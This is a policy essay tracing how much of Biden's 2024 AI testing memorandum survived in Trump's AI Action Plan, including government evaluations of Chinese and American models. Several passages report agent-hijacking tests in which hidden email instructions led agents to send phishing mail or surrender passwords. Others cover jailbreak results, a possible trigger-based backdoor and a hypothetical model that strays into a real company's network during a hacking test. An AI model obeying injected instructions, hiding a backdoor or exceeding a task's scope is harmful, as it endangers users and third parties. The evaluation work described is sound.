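The plan shifts the focus from how AI developers address harassment and impersonation to how courts handle fake evidence. Biden wanted the institute's guidance to tell developers how to address the use of models to harass or impersonate people, and suggested research on detecting and labelling fake images and videos. The plan's section on synthetic media is mainly about fake evidence in legal cases. It recommends that NIST consider turning its evaluation programme for deepfake detectors into a formal guideline, and that the Justice Department help shape the rules of evidence.

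The plan also cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law Trump had already signed that targets sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. That statute helps victims of such abuse more than voluntary guidance that NIST never finished. The plan offers much less to people whose voices have been cloned by fraudsters.

The plan dropped tests for discrimination more completely than anything else on Biden's list. The memorandum said that voluntary testing should, "as appropriate", address risks to civil rights and liberties, including privacy, bias and freedom of expression. The plan includes no such tests, and it recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

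The plan kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. A tester following the memorandum might have checked whether a model rated identical job applications differently when the applicant's name changed. Under the plan, the government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", so an official would look for political slant instead. Both documents treat free expression as important. The plan treats privacy mostly as a matter of data security, for example when it refers to "privacy attacks" on AI systems.

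It is hard to say how much testing was lost when Trump's advisers removed this instruction. The institute had hardly begun to carry it out in public, and its published test of o1 did not cover discrimination or privacy.

### American models as a preview of foreign ones

The most interesting addition is an argument for testing. The AI Action Plan says that because American companies lead in AI, the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess.

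Under the memorandum, a test had largely served its purpose if the developer fixed the problem before release. If tests are also meant to preview what foreign models will be able to do, officials also need to know what the model could do without the fix, because a foreign company may soon publish an equally capable model that lacks it.

The argument depends on how far ahead American companies are. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought the lead was closer to three months.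 So if testers found a dangerous skill in an American model in January, officials might have until between April and September before a Chinese model had it too.

The eight-month figure comes from a statistical method designed for exams. The institute gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It estimates the abilities from results on many benchmarks and compares the best American and Chinese models by release date. On the institute's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

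A single number like this doesn't show how much the gap between two models varies by task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 32% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

Testing one company's model gives the best preview of a rival's model when the tests measure capabilities, because rival companies build their models in broadly similar ways. It does not reveal traits that the rival puts into its own model. Testing Claude, for example, cannot show whether a Chinese model has a backdoor or follows the Chinese Communist Party line, so someone has to test the Chinese model itself.

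The institute's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, also contains some of the best recent public evidence about dangerous American models. For comparison, the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. On a benchmark about exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available targets and GLM-5.2 captured 21%. The public versions of the American models have those safeguards on, so the companies had presumably given the institute special access. The report came out in July 2026, a month after officials paused the institute's public reports on its reviews.

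### The tests of Chinese models

Policymakers in Washington were worried about Chinese models well before the plan. Tim Fist told the House science committee that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had surprised Washington even though the company's research was public. The House committee on China alleged that DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China and that its model covertly censored answers. Some of the concern was about the older hazards. In a question to Anthropic (2025), Representative Haley Stevens recalled the company's testimony that R1 could answer questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic urged Congress to authorise the institute permanently so that it could evaluate domestic and foreign systems.

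Lutnick had already told the institute in June 2025 to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and "malign foreign influence." The plan repeated this instruction and added research on whether Chinese models follow Chinese Communist Party talking points. It also called for the institute to help intelligence agencies collect and share information about foreign AI projects.

The first major result was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published ten weeks after the plan. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.

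The security results were more striking. In a hijacking test, an AI agent working for a user encounters a hostile instruction, perhaps hidden in an email, to do something else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or handed over the user's passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

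Later reports covered less ground and were less one-sided:

| Model and date of report | Capability | Security and safeguards | Propaganda and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak | Four times as many misleading party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, behind American leaders | No result | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
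| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to an American model from six months earlier | Mixed | No result |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well behind American leaders at hacking | Did not stop attempts at hacking | No result |

CAISI's Kimi K2 Thinking result shows why the language of a test matters, because testing the model only in English would have revealed little censorship. The model's scores are not comparable with those in the first DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

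None of the three 2026 reports has a result for propaganda or censorship, which supports Khanna's complaint that the institute had stopped covering them. The institute did cover the older hazards again. The GLM-5.2 report found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when the task was simply to develop an exploit, though none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 the institute had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

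### Objections to the DeepSeek report

The September 2025 report was politically useful. Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that it might win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "hit piece". Hartford makes uncensored AI models and has an obvious interest in open models, but several of the objections deserve an answer.

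Hartford is right that the report's published findings include no backdoor. They describe a model that is poorly protected rather than sabotaged, so Lutnick's conclusion goes beyond them. Still, a backdoor could be very hard to find. Fist raised the possibility in testimony of a model that changes its behaviour when it detects that it is running in an American organisation. Testers who did not reproduce the trigger would see nothing unusual.

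Hartford also objects to the private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. Keeping some questions secret makes sense because developers can train a model on public ones, deliberately or by accident. V4 Pro trailed American models by about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but by eight months on the institute's suite. The institute says it committed to its suite in advance. Outsiders have to take its word on the private benchmarks, which is easier when an office has a reputation for independence.

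The institute tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss but not Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, so the complaint that it ignored other open models is only partly right. Hartford's point about political bias is stronger, because the institute checked how often American models repeated Chinese narratives but did not check any model for American ones. The plan does not call for such a check, and its test of American models for "ideological bias" concerns government purchasing.

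### The argument over the new name

In the Commerce Department's statement on the 2025 renaming, Lutnick said that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". The following day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

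The institute's record also offers little support for the charge of regulation. It had no power to regulate, and its published tests covered subjects such as hacking and biology. Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's wider AI policy, since Executive Order 14110 required some companies to report to the government.

Critics thought the new name would shrink the institute's ambitions. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Security* granted that a security approach is well documented and measurable, but called it "potentially narrow". It argued that safety implies committing to minimise harm in general, consider long-term risks and prevent catastrophes. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also saw a move away from safety towards rapid development, but expected the institute's main role to stay much the same.

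An institute's name has been a poor guide to its work. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name but kept testing for a wide range of dangers. In 2025 Lutnick renamed the American office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither word. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The critics' fears about catastrophic weapons were exaggerated, because cyber, chemical and biological dangers stayed on Lutnick's list and the plan also named nuclear ones. Their fears about long-term risks were more justified. Since Trump repealed the memorandum, no public order has required anyone to test whether an American model might act maliciously on its own or help build other models that would.

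## Competing judgments on how much survived

Informed people have reached four different judgments about how much of the memorandum survived, partly because they wrote at different times. Analysts in July 2025 compared the two documents a few days after the plan came out, and some had expected much worse. By the summer of 2026, critics had seen officials tell a testing institute to stop publishing.

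### The core survived

Several security analysts welcomed the plan and seemed relieved by it. Caleb Withers recalled in the annotated excerpt from CNAS that it had at first been unclear whether the institute would survive the new administration. In IAPS's collection of staff reactions, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien counted 17 mentions of the institute in the plan and called this exciting, since its existence had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier. Bullock listed the evaluation section first among ten highlights and thought that guarding against the dangers it covers should be a bipartisan priority.

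Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agreed. In *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump’s AI Action Plan*, a Council on Foreign Relations collection by Brandt, Duffy and colleagues, he listed frontier model evaluation and biosecurity among the parts of the plan "consistent with an ongoing bipartisan approach".

This verdict looks stronger now on testing before release than it did then. The plan never recommended such testing, but when the institute announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said the agreements allowed it. According to Fortune (2026), the institute also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had still not released. Biden had asked it to pursue tests of two such models. The total does not separate work under Biden from work under Trump, or show how thorough the tests were, but it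 is hard to reconcile with the idea that early testing stopped.

These analysts also had reservations. Horowitz feared that agencies would not follow through without dedicated funding. Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out that the three executive orders issued with the plan all promoted AI, and asked whether the security recommendations would get orders too.

### Security replaced safety

The Congressional Research Service wrote in July 2026 of an "apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. Its example of safety was building human values into AI, and its example of security was protecting AI from cyberattack. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon fits neither example well. CRS was also comparing Biden's 2023 executive order with Trump's of June 2026, not the memorandum with the plan. The same paper found that Trump's order broadly continued the federal reliance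 on voluntary evaluation, so it is also evidence of continuity.

Some people expected this shift. Early in 2025 the law firm Steptoe noted that the administration associated "AI safety" with censorship and political bias, but predicted that the administration would strengthen national security rules on AI. Part of the shift may also have happened under Biden. The Cipher Brief's (2024) interview with Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, opened with a panelist's remark that the memorandum and Biden's AI order seemed to come from different administrations.

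Sebastian Mallaby made the charge more harshly in the Council's collection. He argued that Biden had balanced three aims: leading China, spreading AI through the economy, and reducing risks, including the risk of AI that does not share human interests. Trump, he wrote, pursued the first two at the expense of the third. His main evidence was Trump's support for open models, which is a weak basis for judging the plan's approach to testing, and he conceded that Biden had also avoided the problem of open models. Oliver Guest and O'Brien of IAPS objected more precisely that a plan about winning a race with China downplays a danger both countries may share, powerful AI that no human controls.

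Critics focused on civil liberties used yet another standard. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in NSPM-11. That criticism mostly concerns how the government uses AI, and it could be valid even if an administration tested models for weapons risks very well.

### A harmful policy ended

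The Trump administration judges that little survived and considers this good. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that Trump "eliminated the Biden Administration’s overreaching and harmful AI policies" as soon as he returned to office.

This claim has a coherent version. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government, and his memorandum combined testing for weapons risks with work on bias and discrimination. An official could say that Trump removed that requirement and the social agenda, and that joint model testing by willing companies and expert agencies was never the harmful part. In July 2025, Brad Carson of ARI similarly described the plan as more oversight with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations".

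The slogan is overstated. Trump left the memorandum in force for sixteen months, and the fact sheet announced an order that gave the government early access to new models. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, quoted in The Week's *AI*, mocked Trump for calling things stupid and later finding them "important and structurally necessary", citing Biden's voluntary testing as the example.

### The form remained and the substance drained away

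Transformer made this argument most fully, in July 2026. It judged that the institute had been "sidelined" but was not under threat. Testers kept testing, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to them. In June, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) had reported a similar complaint from critics, who warned that Executive Order 14409 offered "performative reassurances" and would change little about how companies release models. According to the headline, cost-cutters had also gutted the government's security teams.

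The June critics were wrong about releases, since within weeks officials had restricted Anthropic's newest models and delayed one of OpenAI's. Transformer's narrower point is better supported, because the test results seem to have had little influence on those decisions. In July 2025, Jessica Brandt had asked what would happen when an evaluation showed that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and who would decide whether the developer's fixes were sufficient. A year later, such decisions apparently depended on who won the argument in the White House.

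But "drained away" implies that the institute once had influence. No public account seems to show that its 2024 findings delayed a release or forced a change to a model. Some of what critics describe as decline may be weakness that existed from the start but became visible only when the stakes rose.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), published in late August, was more favourable. It checked all 103 recommendations, by its count, against public evidence and judged 7 complete, 54 partly implemented and 9 in progress. It could not verify the other 33. It ranked the institute's evaluations, along with two presidential memoranda, as the best public evidence that the administration was carrying out the national security recommendations. However, it found no public record of how agencies use the results, which is close to Transformer's complaint.

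### Who changed their mind

After June 2026, hardly anyone publicly assessed how much of the memorandum had survived. Bullock came closest, telling Transformer in July 2026 that it would be good for the American institute to be able to do what the British one does. Bullock expected serious interest in strengthening it only after "some scary thing happens". Bullock sounded gloomier than a year earlier, but had always said that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

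In Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, published the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Marron welcomed the order as a step towards the institutions the country needs. It was the kind of security order Marron had found missing in 2025.

Withers became more cautious well before the institute's troubles. In November 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, called the plan a solid but "high-level blueprint". They expected voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as companies had more to lose from openness, and wanted the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case that happened. Horowitz's view barely changed. In a June 2026 commentary with Nguyen, Horowitz again found mostly continuity, this time in military AI policy.

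None of them seems to have withdrawn the July 2025 judgment that the plan kept the core of the testing programme. They had no need to, because they were judging the plan's text, which has not changed. The administration made the biggest reversal, in the two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

### Whether voluntary and secret tests count

If only compulsory testing counts, the 2024 memorandum contained little testing that could have survived. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) praised Biden's text but urged the government to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements. That is a fair criticism of both Biden and Trump, but it does not show that anything was lost under Trump, because Biden's testing also depended on companies' consent.

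The 2026 arrangement relies on developers' consent, and the Congressional Research Service named three ways it could miss a dangerous model: a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Theo Bearman of IAPS added that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them. The programme would look much weaker if a leading developer refused access and released its model anyway without consequences. No such refusal seems to have become public so far.

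Secrecy is harder to judge, since Biden never required publication either, though the President was to get a yearly report. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in October 2026 that the National Security Agency's director now both helps set the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, since they have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The government could then keep the tests secret while still having them checked.

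Officials and developers could provide better evidence without revealing secrets. Officials could publish a list of the models tested, with dates. A developer could credit American testers with finding a flaw that it fixed before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic have credited British testers. Several such credits would be good reason to believe the unpublished work is useful.

### Whether autonomy and accidents belong on the list

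Biden's memorandum included autonomy in the institute's tests, but not accidents. People who agree on what the texts say can still disagree about how much survived, because they worry about different risks. Someone who thinks only weapons and cyberattacks pose catastrophic risks will find that the plan kept nearly the full list, while someone who most fears losing control of AI will find that it dropped the most important item.

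The second group includes some of the plan's admirers. Withers and colleagues at CNAS listed loss of control among the dangers that demand serious attention. Bearman wanted officials deciding which models the 2026 order covers to consider a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and its ability to speed up AI research by itself. O'Brien wanted the process to include models that companies use internally and never release, because they may be the most capable.

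Some dangers don't fit neatly under misuse, accident or autonomy. Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice network, and it strays into a real company's network instead. The testers asked for hacking, but nobody wanted that company hacked. An ordinary cyber test would measure whether the model could break in, but would probably miss its willingness to continue when something looked wrong. If a case like this caused serious damage, it would be very hard to defend leaving such behaviour out of government tests. The plan's omission would matter much less if there were evidence that the institute already looks for this behaviour in unpublished work.

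### Whether a recommendation is as good as an order

Public evidence suggests that the plan's recommendation to evaluate frontier models was followed more fully than many of Biden's orders. The institute produced a series of evaluations after July 2025. There is no public evidence that agencies produced the roadmap or ran the pilot project that Biden ordered for classified chemical and biological tests, though both had deadlines.

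This is a reasonable argument against treating legal force as the main measure of survival, but it compares a task that powerful people wanted done with tasks they may not have cared about. An order is most useful for tasks that lack powerful support, because it makes a specific agency responsible and gives a conscientious official something to cite when the budget is tight. Marron warned in 2025 that agencies losing staff and money would have to choose between priorities.

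The best evidence would be the reports that agencies owed the President on 21 July 2025, describing what they had done about each of their tasks. If the Energy Department and others sent them, Biden's orders still had influence under a White House that disliked his AI policy. If no agency did, the orders had probably stopped having any effect long before the repeal.

Controls on chip exports are a useful comparison. The Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. As of August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, the Trump administration had yet to make major revisions to those controls. It did rescind their newest addition, the AI Diffusion Framework, a much broader set of rules on access to computing power worldwide that Biden's officials issued in January 2025.

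Companies that ignore those export controls break the law, whereas Biden's testing tasks bound only agencies, and no outsider could sue to enforce them. But this legal difference can't be the whole explanation, since a president can also have export rules rewritten, and both parties wanted to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2025 Shaw observed that national security policy has traditionally shown a good deal of continuity between administrations. Testing for weapons risks fits that tradition, which alone makes it risky to credit any single document for its survival.

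### Whether testing would have continued anyway

Hopkins described the plan's evaluation provision as "in accordance with" a similar one in the memorandum. The resemblance alone does not show that Trump's advisers kept the testing because Biden had ordered it, and there are several other plausible explanations.

Both documents describe existing work. Tests of Claude for nuclear risks and the AI Safety Institute's first agreements with companies predated the memorandum. Biden's staff may have been recording, and trying to expand, what agencies and companies had already chosen to do.

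The plan's drafters may also have included model evaluations because outside groups asked for them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, called for a "fast and effective national security-focused model evaluation capacity" in its submission on the plan. IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* listed evaluations led by the AI Safety Institute among the priorities it had recommended and the plan had adopted. Advocacy groups tend to claim credit for policies, and more than one can do so for the same sentence, but their submissions still show that the drafters had sources for the idea other than Biden's memorandum. The memorandum may have influenced those submissions, though, and so shaped the plan indirectly.

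Companies and agencies had their own reasons to support government testing. No AI company can lawfully check its model against nuclear weapons secrets by itself, and government testing gives a company some protection from blame if a released model later causes harm. The TRAINS Taskforce continued to expand after the institute was renamed, according to a note in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that describes its membership as of May 2026. Agencies rarely lend experts to a group they consider useless, though Lutnick had told the institute to work with several of them.

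Events explain the administration's change of course in 2026 better than the memorandum does. The Week's roundup listed three causes, none of them the memorandum: Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries had begun to write their own AI rules, and David Sacks had left the post of AI adviser in March.

The timing of the public evaluations is weak evidence that Biden's deadlines were not driving the work. If they had been, one would expect a burst of activity around April 2025 and a drop after Trump repealed the memorandum in June 2026. The evaluations instead run from September 2025 to July 2026, and two came out the month after the repeal. But publication dates are a poor guide to when testers did their work. Trump also signed his own testing order in the same week as the repeal, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

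Measures with broad company support fared better than those without it. Companies, agencies and outside experts supported early access to general-purpose models, and it continued. Manufacturers and AI companies supported DNA screening, and it grew stronger. The yearly reports, the 30-day rule for sharing results, the chemical and biological roadmap and the publishing standards for biological models lacked comparable company support. There is no public sign that agencies carried them out, though some of that work was classified or internal to government and would not have been visible anyway. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if demand, more than Biden's memorandum, kept the testing going.

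Some kind of testing would probably have continued without the memorandum. Its distinctive contribution was the duties that nobody else was pressing for, and most of those disappeared. It may also have protected the institute in early 2025, when the institute's future was in doubt and its main presidential mandate came from the memorandum, though nobody involved seems to have said so publicly.

Drafts of the plan, or testimony from the people who wrote it, could change this assessment. So could the recommendation on NSM-25 that the national security adviser owed Trump by March 2025. If the adviser recommended keeping the memorandum because agencies were relying on its testing orders, the memorandum would deserve much more of the credit.
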